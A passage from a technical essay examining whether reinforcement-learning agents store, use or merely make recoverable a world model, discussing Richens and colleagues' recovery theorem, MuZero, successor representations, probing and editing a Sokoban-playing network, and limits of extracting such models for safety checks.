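Certification gives a much tighter bound when the agent is nearly perfect on the transition. At a failure rate of 0.4 the bound is useless, and more trials would barely help, because the bound's second term doesn't depend on N.

The certification algorithm also needs the true transition probability as an input. It uses the agent's choices to calculate a range of probabilities for which those choices would be good enough, and it issues a certificate only if the true probability lies in that range. As Lu and colleagues point out, only this check uses the true value, and the estimate comes from the agent's choices alone. But the error bound applies only to certified transitions, so without the true value, or a very reliable estimate of it, an observer has no guarantee that the result is accurate.

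The algorithm therefore can't discover how an unknown environment works. It is useful for auditing an agent in an environment the observer already understands, for instance from a simulator or extensive logs, where it can show which transitions the agent takes into account correctly. It checks only which option the agent picks, not whether the agent could carry it out. Certification from behavior alone is one of the paper's suggestions for future work.

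In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents planned with models they had estimated from 4,000 random steps. With 100 trials, 7.3% of the transitions passed the filter at a failure rate of 0.01, and 29.2% at 0.1. The estimates for these certified transitions were much more accurate than those for the rest. But the filter almost guarantees this, because it uses the true probabilities to reject transitions for which the agent's choices are far off.

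A test in a maze with 625 states gives better evidence that certification is useful. The agent consistently fetched a key and opened a door, a task that depended on certified transitions. It often got stuck in loops on a similar task, fetching a pen and writing on paper, which depended on transitions that had failed certification.

### Does MuZero qualify?

A MuZero agent trained on one reward function doesn't meet the premises, because it has no input for a goal. It has a single policy, so the observer can't see how it would act for other goals. In the original five-state environment, the agent's choice to go left shows only that left is at least as good as right for the current rewards. The equal-probability model, in which left leads straight to one of the two ends, has the same best policy, so the observer can't tell from the policy which of the two environments is real.

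To qualify, MuZero would need the goal as an additional input, and training on many goals with a reward for completing each one. It would also need a record of its progress, because the original Atari version receives only the last 32 frames, while the 20 trials in the example take about 60 steps (three for each trip from state 1 through a room and an end). It would have to discount little or not at all, because otherwise it might prefer the option it expects to finish sooner. It would also have to choose the most visited action instead of drawing one at random, unless the observer used one of the procedures for randomized policies.

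All this makes it possible for the agent to meet the premises, but it must still learn to achieve the goals with a bounded failure rate. If it did, its policy would contain a recoverable model, whether or not its search used that model.

An observer with access to the agent's values could use simpler goals. For example, the undiscounted value of "take left in state 1 and be in room 2 at the next step" is the transition probability, 0.7. Richens and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* that agents trained on a sufficiently rich set of reward functions encode a unique and accurate transition model in their values. In experiments, a few reward functions were enough in tasks such as MountainCar. One agent had learned to move a simulated arm to target positions. Policies trained only on the model recovered from its values were also nearly optimal for velocity goals.

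### Agents with partial models

An agent with a partial model may qualify in a reduced version of its environment. The squirrel with three features can learn to achieve goals about its own position and the hawk's, and an observer could then recover how those change. It would fail at goals about the cloud. An agent that treats some actions as impossible can't complete 20 trials of one of them. An agent whose model covers only whole options, such as "go left and continue to the end", can't plan for a subgoal about the next step. Testing single transitions suits these agents better than the original theorem does, because gaps in their models would not affect the results for other transitions.

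### Why rewards on states are not enough for a successor agent

A successor agent comes closer than MuZero, because it accepts any reward function on states without further training. An observer could therefore query it with many different reward functions. But its outputs depend on the policy under which it learned its table, and it may choose badly when a new reward calls for a different policy.

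Even an agent that was optimal for every reward on states would not reveal all the transitions. Suppose that in a second version of the five-state environment, both actions in state 1 lead to an empty end 6 half the time, and otherwise work as before. The expected visits to states 1 to 6 are then:

| Action in state 1 | Original environment | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 0.9, 0, 0.81, 0, 0 | 1, 0.45, 0, 0.405, 0, 0.45 |
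| Right | 1, 0, 0.9, 0, 0.81, 0 | 1, 0, 0.45, 0, 0.405, 0.45 |

In every column, the difference between left and right is half as large in the second version as in the original, so the same action is better in both, whatever the rewards are. An observer who sees only the agent's choices therefore can't tell whether left always leads to room 2 or does so half the time.

The goal "reach room 2 in more than 14 of 20 trials" would distinguish the two versions if the ends led back to state 1. But a reward that depends only on the current state can't express this goal, because it is the same on the first visit to room 2 as on the fifteenth. The theorem's goals are ordered sequences, in which what counts as success depends on what has already happened.

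One solution is to include the agent's progress in the state. For 20 trials of one transition, there are 231 combinations of trials completed and successes so far, and two possible first actions, so the five states become 2,310. The table grows from 25 entries per action to more than five million. The agent would also need policies that pursue these goals, either stored in advance, as with successor features, or learned as a continuous family, as in a forward-backward representation. It too would have to give up most of its discounting. An observer who can read the original table, which has separate rows for each action, needs none of this and can get the transitions by inverting the table.

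## Whether the agent has a world model and uses it

An observer can invert a successor agent's table to get transition probabilities, but the agent itself only multiplies expected visits by rewards. Whether such an agent "has a world model" depends on which of three claims one has in mind:

- A transition model is recoverable from the agent. An outside observer can calculate it from the agent's policy or stored tables.
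- The agent stores a transition model. Some part of its memory, weights or activations represents what follows each action, and a simple rule is enough to read it.
- The agent uses a transition model. It draws on the model's predictions when it chooses, so changing the predictions can change its choices.

An agent can store and use a model that nobody could recover from its policy. For example, a planner might have a correct model of every transition but pursue only one reward function. An agent can also store a model without using it. A Q-learning agent might count its transitions but never use the counts. Its memory would then contain a correct transition model, but erasing the counts would not change any of the agent's choices.

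### What researchers call a world model

Richens and colleagues define a world model as any approximation of the environment's transition probabilities with error at most ε. A bound of 1 excludes nothing, so the definition is informative only when ε is small. They deliberately exclude representations of the current state alone, since an agent cannot plan with those. The definition does not require the model to be in a particular location. When they write that an agent contains a world model, they mean that the agent's policy determines one, so the model is recoverable from the policy.

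Other authors use the term much more loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and defines it broadly as "a learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state, or dynamics" and supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Zhu notes that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model. This definition suits an introduction that has to cover video generators as well as planners, but nearly every agent described so far would meet it, including a Q-learning agent that cannot predict where moving left leads.

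Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, apply the term "world model" to such a model-free agent. It plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft in which a player can collect a diamond only with an iron pickaxe. The researchers edited game states and compared the agent's value estimates. In 95.61% of cases, the state with both a diamond and an iron pickaxe had a higher value than the versions lacking one or both. In 99.31% of cases, a state with a ripe plant, which the agent can eat, had a higher value than one with an unripe plant. The value function therefore responds to the right combinations of features, but it returns only one number per state. A table can also correctly rank room 2 above room 3 without containing any information about which action leads to which room.

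In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) instead say that a network contains a world model if a simple function (typically linear) turns its internal activations into a simplified description of the world. They add further conditions to exclude trivial cases. The model is learned if no equally simple function could compute the same description from the network's input, and emergent if none could compute it from the output. It is causal if the description determines some aspect of what the network does.

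Li and colleagues' standard example is a network that other researchers had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Holding that neuron at zero made the network write negative text, and holding it at one made the text positive, so the neuron had a causal effect on the output. They also describe how a model can fail this condition. If only one part of a network's activations affects the output, a perfect world model in the other part makes no difference.

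These criteria distinguish storing a model from using one, but they cover only the state of the world. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work. A robot could meet all the criteria by representing its position in the corridor, without representing where a turn would take it.

*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) gives the strictest definition. It calls a latent model of a deterministic environment faithful if each predicted latent state equals the encoding of what actually follows and no two different states share an encoding. MuZero's loss enforces neither condition. A model that drops the picture on the corridor's television fails the second condition, even if it is perfect for every task the robot will ever have.

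### Why the same policy gives the same model

Recovery from a policy cannot establish that an agent stores or uses a transition model. The argument has four steps:

1. The procedure takes the agent's policy as its only input.
2. Two agents with the same policy therefore yield the same recovered model.
3. Two agents with the same policy can work in completely different ways.
4. The recovered model therefore cannot show what either of them computes with.

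A table of precomputed actions illustrates the third step. In the version of the five-state environment where the ends lead back to state 1, left reaches room 2 with probability 0.7. An engineer uses the true probabilities to work out the best action for every counting goal of the form "at most k of 20" or "more than k of 20", writes these actions into a table and deletes the probabilities. With 21 values of k and 2,310 combinations of state and progress, the table has about 48,500 entries for this one transition. An agent using this table starts with right for k up to 13 and with left from k = 14. The observer gets the same estimate, 0.675, from this agent as from a planner that works out each answer.

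The table's entries belong to separate goals, and the agent never combines them. An observer can use them to work out the probability, so one could object that the table does store it in scattered form. But editing the table has different effects from editing a planner's model. Changing 0.7 to 0.5 in the planner's model moves the flip from 14 to 10, which changes four of its answers at once. Getting the same result in the table takes four separate edits, because editing one answer doesn't change the others. Li and colleagues deny, in a similar case, that a program has a model of tic-tac-toe merely because it looks up the next board for every sequence of moves.

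The argument also applies to revaluation tests. The small table would fail them, because it contains nothing about what to do after a change. But a policy in the theorem's sense can depend on the agent's whole history, including any new experience in the changed rooms. An infinitely large table with an action for every history would therefore respond to the change as a planner does. To tell this table from a planner, an observer would need something other than choices, such as response times or access to the agent's memory.

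A better objection is that no real agent could be such a table. The theorem requires competence at every goal up to a given depth. The five-state environment has 3,072 possible subgoals, because a subgoal can be any set of state-action pairs, to be reached now, at the next step or eventually. These subgoals form about 10¹⁴³ sequences of length 41, but the environment has only 50 transition probabilities. Any physical agent that met the theorem's requirement in full would have to calculate its actions from something much smaller than a list of answers.

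That is a good reason to expect some compact store of knowledge inside a very general agent. It doesn't show that the store is a one-step transition model, since it could instead contain expected visits or predictions over longer time spans. The proof itself uses only the counting goals, and a table covering them for all 50 transitions would need about 2.4 million entries, which fits easily on an ordinary computer.

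### A planner with a wrong model

An agent can also plan and make the correct choice but still expect the wrong thing. Suppose its model gives left only a 60% chance of reaching room 2. The agent is also biased towards right, and starts with left only if its model gives the option "at most k" at least an 80% chance.

| k | True chance of at most k | Chance in the agent's model | Best first action | Agent's first action |
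|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.228 | 0.584 | Right | Right |
| 13 | 0.392 | 0.750 | Right | Right |
| 14 | 0.584 | 0.874 | Left | Left |
| 15 | 0.762 | 0.949 | Left | Left |

The two errors cancel, so the agent makes the best choice for every k. The observer's estimate is again 0.675, which is close to the truth but is not the number the agent plans with.

The trick works only because there are few trials. With 100 trials, the same agent would switch to left at k = 64 instead of 70. It would then bet on "at most 64", which has about a 12% chance, and the observer's estimate would fall to 0.635. Deeper goals therefore expose a fixed bias. A bias that grew with the number of trials could hide the error at any depth, but one might then reasonably count the bias as part of what the agent has learned about left.

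Real agents show a less artificial version of this. MuZero's policy prior keeps its search near actions for which its model is more accurate. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found similar compensation in TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a latent model and also learns a policy and a value function. They removed the policy, value function and reward predictor, and planned with the latent dynamics alone. The agent did as well as before where the model's predictions were accurate. Its reward dropped sharply when it had learned to swing up a pendulum or balance a pole from images, because the model's predictions were nearly useless there.

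They measured accuracy as the share of variation in the real encodings that the model's predictions account for. The table compares TD-MPC2 with LeWM, which learns a latent model without rewards and has no value function to rely on instead. Both had to swing up and balance a pole on a cart.

| Agent and input | Accuracy after 10 steps | Accuracy after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
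| TD-MPC2, one image plus velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM, true state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM, one image plus velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

With image inputs, TD-MPC2 earned more than four times as much reward as LeWM, even though its model was far worse. LeWM had to use its model to plan the whole swing, which takes more than 30 steps, while TD-MPC2 could rely on learned values. A version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks showed no correlation across those tasks between reward and model accuracy.

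The test episodes used random actions, so the models may be more accurate for actions the agents would choose, as He and colleagues found for MuZero. But TD-MPC2 plans with its model whether or not the model is accurate. Good performance is therefore weak evidence about what an agent's model predicts, even when the agent certainly uses one.

### What Richens and colleagues claim

None of this contradicts the theorem. Richens and colleagues write that it proves the existence of a world model encoded in the policy, "not its specific use", and that it supports no deeper claims about what the agent knows. Their point is that learning the policy takes at least as much information as learning the model. This also holds for the frozen table, because the engineer needed the probabilities to fill it in.

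Richens and colleagues also draw a stronger conclusion, that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This is right if it means that no training method can avoid acquiring the information. It doesn't follow that designers should build agents with explicit models, because an agent trained without one could hold the same information as expected visits, or in some form nobody has described yet. They do give separate reasons for explicit models, such as learning from less data and being easier to inspect.

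A variant of the procedure recovers the agent's own model, with the same error bound. It assumes that the agent does well by the standard of its own model, rather than in the environment. An observer can use this variant to learn which model an agent has, but not whether it has one, because the variant assumes that it does.

The biased planner shows how loose the bound becomes when an agent's behavior fits its model poorly. At k = 13, the planner picks an option that, according to its own model, is only a third as likely to succeed as the other, so its failure rate by that standard is two thirds on these questions. The bound then guarantees only that the estimate is within about 0.19 of the model's 0.6. An observer who sees only the choices can't calculate this failure rate, because the calculation requires the model the observer is trying to find.

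An alternative is to change what seems to be the model inside the agent and see whether its behavior changes to match. Richens and colleagues object in a footnote that this risks circular reasoning, because the test would presuppose the world model it is meant to establish. They argue that requiring consistent behavior after such interventions assumes that the agent performs well under them. Earlier work by two of them had shown that an agent can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment only if it has learned a causal world model.

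This criticism would be fair if researchers simply assumed the consistency, but those who run the experiment measure it, and they may find that it fails. The theorem similarly assumes competence and derives a model. Its authors defend that assumption on the grounds that competence can be measured, and the same defense works for interventions.

The footnote is more persuasive as a warning against generalizing too far. A successful intervention shows that one representation affects some choices in the situations tested, not that the agent has a complete model and would respond sensibly to any change. Richens and colleagues also point out that researchers usually choose the concepts they look for and train a separate classifier to find them, so part of the model may be in the classifier rather than the agent. Experiments can control for this.

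### Inside a Sokoban agent

The best-studied case is an agent designed without a transition model. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to play Sokoban by ordinary model-free learning, without a search procedure. In Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so a single bad push can make a level unsolvable. The network has three layers of memory cells arranged like the board, and it runs through all of them three times before each move. It solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for the best network they tested with built-in planning machinery.

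Guez and colleagues deliberately used a behaviorist test of planning, asking whether the agent coped with new situations, learned from little data and benefited from time to think. When they made it wait for a few steps before its first move, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. Waiting would not help an agent that only looked up stored answers. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that a retrained version of the agent developed this benefit within 70 million steps of training. These results suggest that the network calculates something before it moves, but they don't show what it calculates.

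Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in the activations of such a network. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square of the board and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Each probe's only input was the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square. These probes did far better than equally simple probes given the board itself, so the network had already computed most of the answer. When the agent had to wait for five steps, the decoded plans became more accurate during the wait.

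The researchers then changed the agent's plans. They built levels with a short and a long route to the same result, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added one of the probe's vectors to the activations to mark the short route as unused, and another to point the agent or the box towards the long route. They counted an intervention as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

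| Route changed | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | From trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | From trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors were as long as the trained ones but had lower success rates, which shows that the test was not bound to succeed. Their results varied widely from one set to another. The experiments also roughly match the conditions of Li and colleagues, since simple probes could not decode the plan from the input, the agent outputs only its next move, and changing the plan changes its behavior.

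However, these probes found a plan, which is different from a transition model. The plan specifies that a particular box will go right from a particular square. A transition model would specify where any box would end up if the agent pushed it right, even for pushes the agent will never make. Bush and colleagues define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by their predicted consequences and acting on them. Their evidence that the network evaluates plans consists mainly of examples in which it started on a route, ran into an obstacle and changed the plan.

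Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found part of the missing explanation in the weights of a network with the same design. They could see the plan in individual channels without using probes. Each of the network's 96 channels is a grid that matches the board. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, a high activation on a square means that a box or the agent will move in a certain direction from there.

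The weights between these channels extend a plan one square at a time. If the channel for "right" is active on one square, the weights activate it on the next square to the right, which is where a push to the right would take the box. Other weights extend the plan backward from the targets, so the two ends of a route can meet in the middle. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a route and erase it. When a box has two possible routes, the more strongly activated one suppresses the other.

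These weights represent how each move changes a position and which moves are impossible, and Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as part of a learned transition model. The network depends on the plans these weights build. Erasing what the path channels carried over from one step to the next reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 non-path channels. Multiplying the extension weights by 1.4 let the agent, trained on 10×10 boards, solve a 40×40 level. The researchers found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other networks they trained separately.

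AI agents have also partly replicated these findings. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms plans. The agents had no internet access and did not see the published results. On average, they rediscovered 8.33 of 11 findings from Bush and colleagues' paper. They were better at finding the network's plans than at changing them, and they did not discover that it searches from both ends. The replication is not fully independent, because Stephen Chung co-authored both papers and the question already pointed towards planning.

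The Sokoban network is the reverse of the frozen table. It stores part of a transition model and uses it, but the theorem gives no way to recover that model from the network's policy, because the network pursues only one kind of goal and because some pushes are irreversible, so the agent can't get from every state to every other. How far the finding extends is uncertain. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a small version of Pac-Man and in a second network design, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Sokoban's rules are also unusually easy to encode in a few weights, because they are deterministic and the same on every square.

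### The three claims for each kind of agent

| Agent | Recoverable? | Stored? | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with one reward function | No. Many environments fit the same values. | No. It stores only values. | No |
| Planner with a one-step model | Yes from its memory, but from its policy only if it handles many goals. | Yes | Yes, at every choice |
| Dyna | As for the planner | Yes | Indirectly. The model updates values between choices. |
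| Planner with a value-equivalent model | Not in general. Different environments can share the same values. | It stores a model, but the transitions may be wrong. | Yes, including any errors |
| MuZero | Not from a policy for one reward function | In latent form. Predicted states need not match real ones. | Yes, in its search, with help from the policy prior and value network |
| Agent with a partial model | At most for what the model covers | In part | Yes, where the model applies |
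| Successor representation | Yes, if the table has rows for each action and all rows fit the same environment | Not as one-step transitions | No. It uses expected visits. |
| Successor features, forward-backward representation | Usually not, because compression loses information | No | No. They use compressed visits. |
| Frozen table for counting goals | Yes | Only scattered over separate answers | No |
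| Sokoban network | Not by the theorem | In part, in the weights | Yes. Its plans depend on those weights. |
| Any agent that meets the theorem's premises | Yes | Unknown without looking inside | Unknown without looking inside |

Small design changes can alter whether an agent has a world model and uses it. A Q-learning agent that replays remembered steps stores and uses a model if a list of past steps counts as a model. SR-MB stores a transition model and uses it to recalculate its table, although it chooses actions by expected visits like any other successor agent.

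### Extracting models for safety

Richens and colleagues suggest using their procedure to make agents safer. Several safety proposals need an accurate model of the environment, for example to check a plan before an agent carries it out. People may be unable to build such a model for an environment they don't understand. If a capable agent's policy contains one, people could extract it, and the extracted model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable.

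Where a model came from doesn't matter for checking what a plan would do, as long as the model is right. But the extracted model is least reliable for rare transitions, which a safety check may depend on.

The procedure can mispredict the agent, because it estimates what the environment will do, which may not be what the agent expects. Suppose the biased planner has to choose between trying left once to reach room 2 and an alternative with a known 65% chance of success, and that its bias doesn't apply to this choice. An overseer who relies on the extracted estimate of 0.675 for left would predict left, but the agent's own model gives left 0.6, so the agent takes the alternative. To predict that, the overseer would need the model the agent plans with, and finding it takes the kind of work researchers have done on the Sokoban network.
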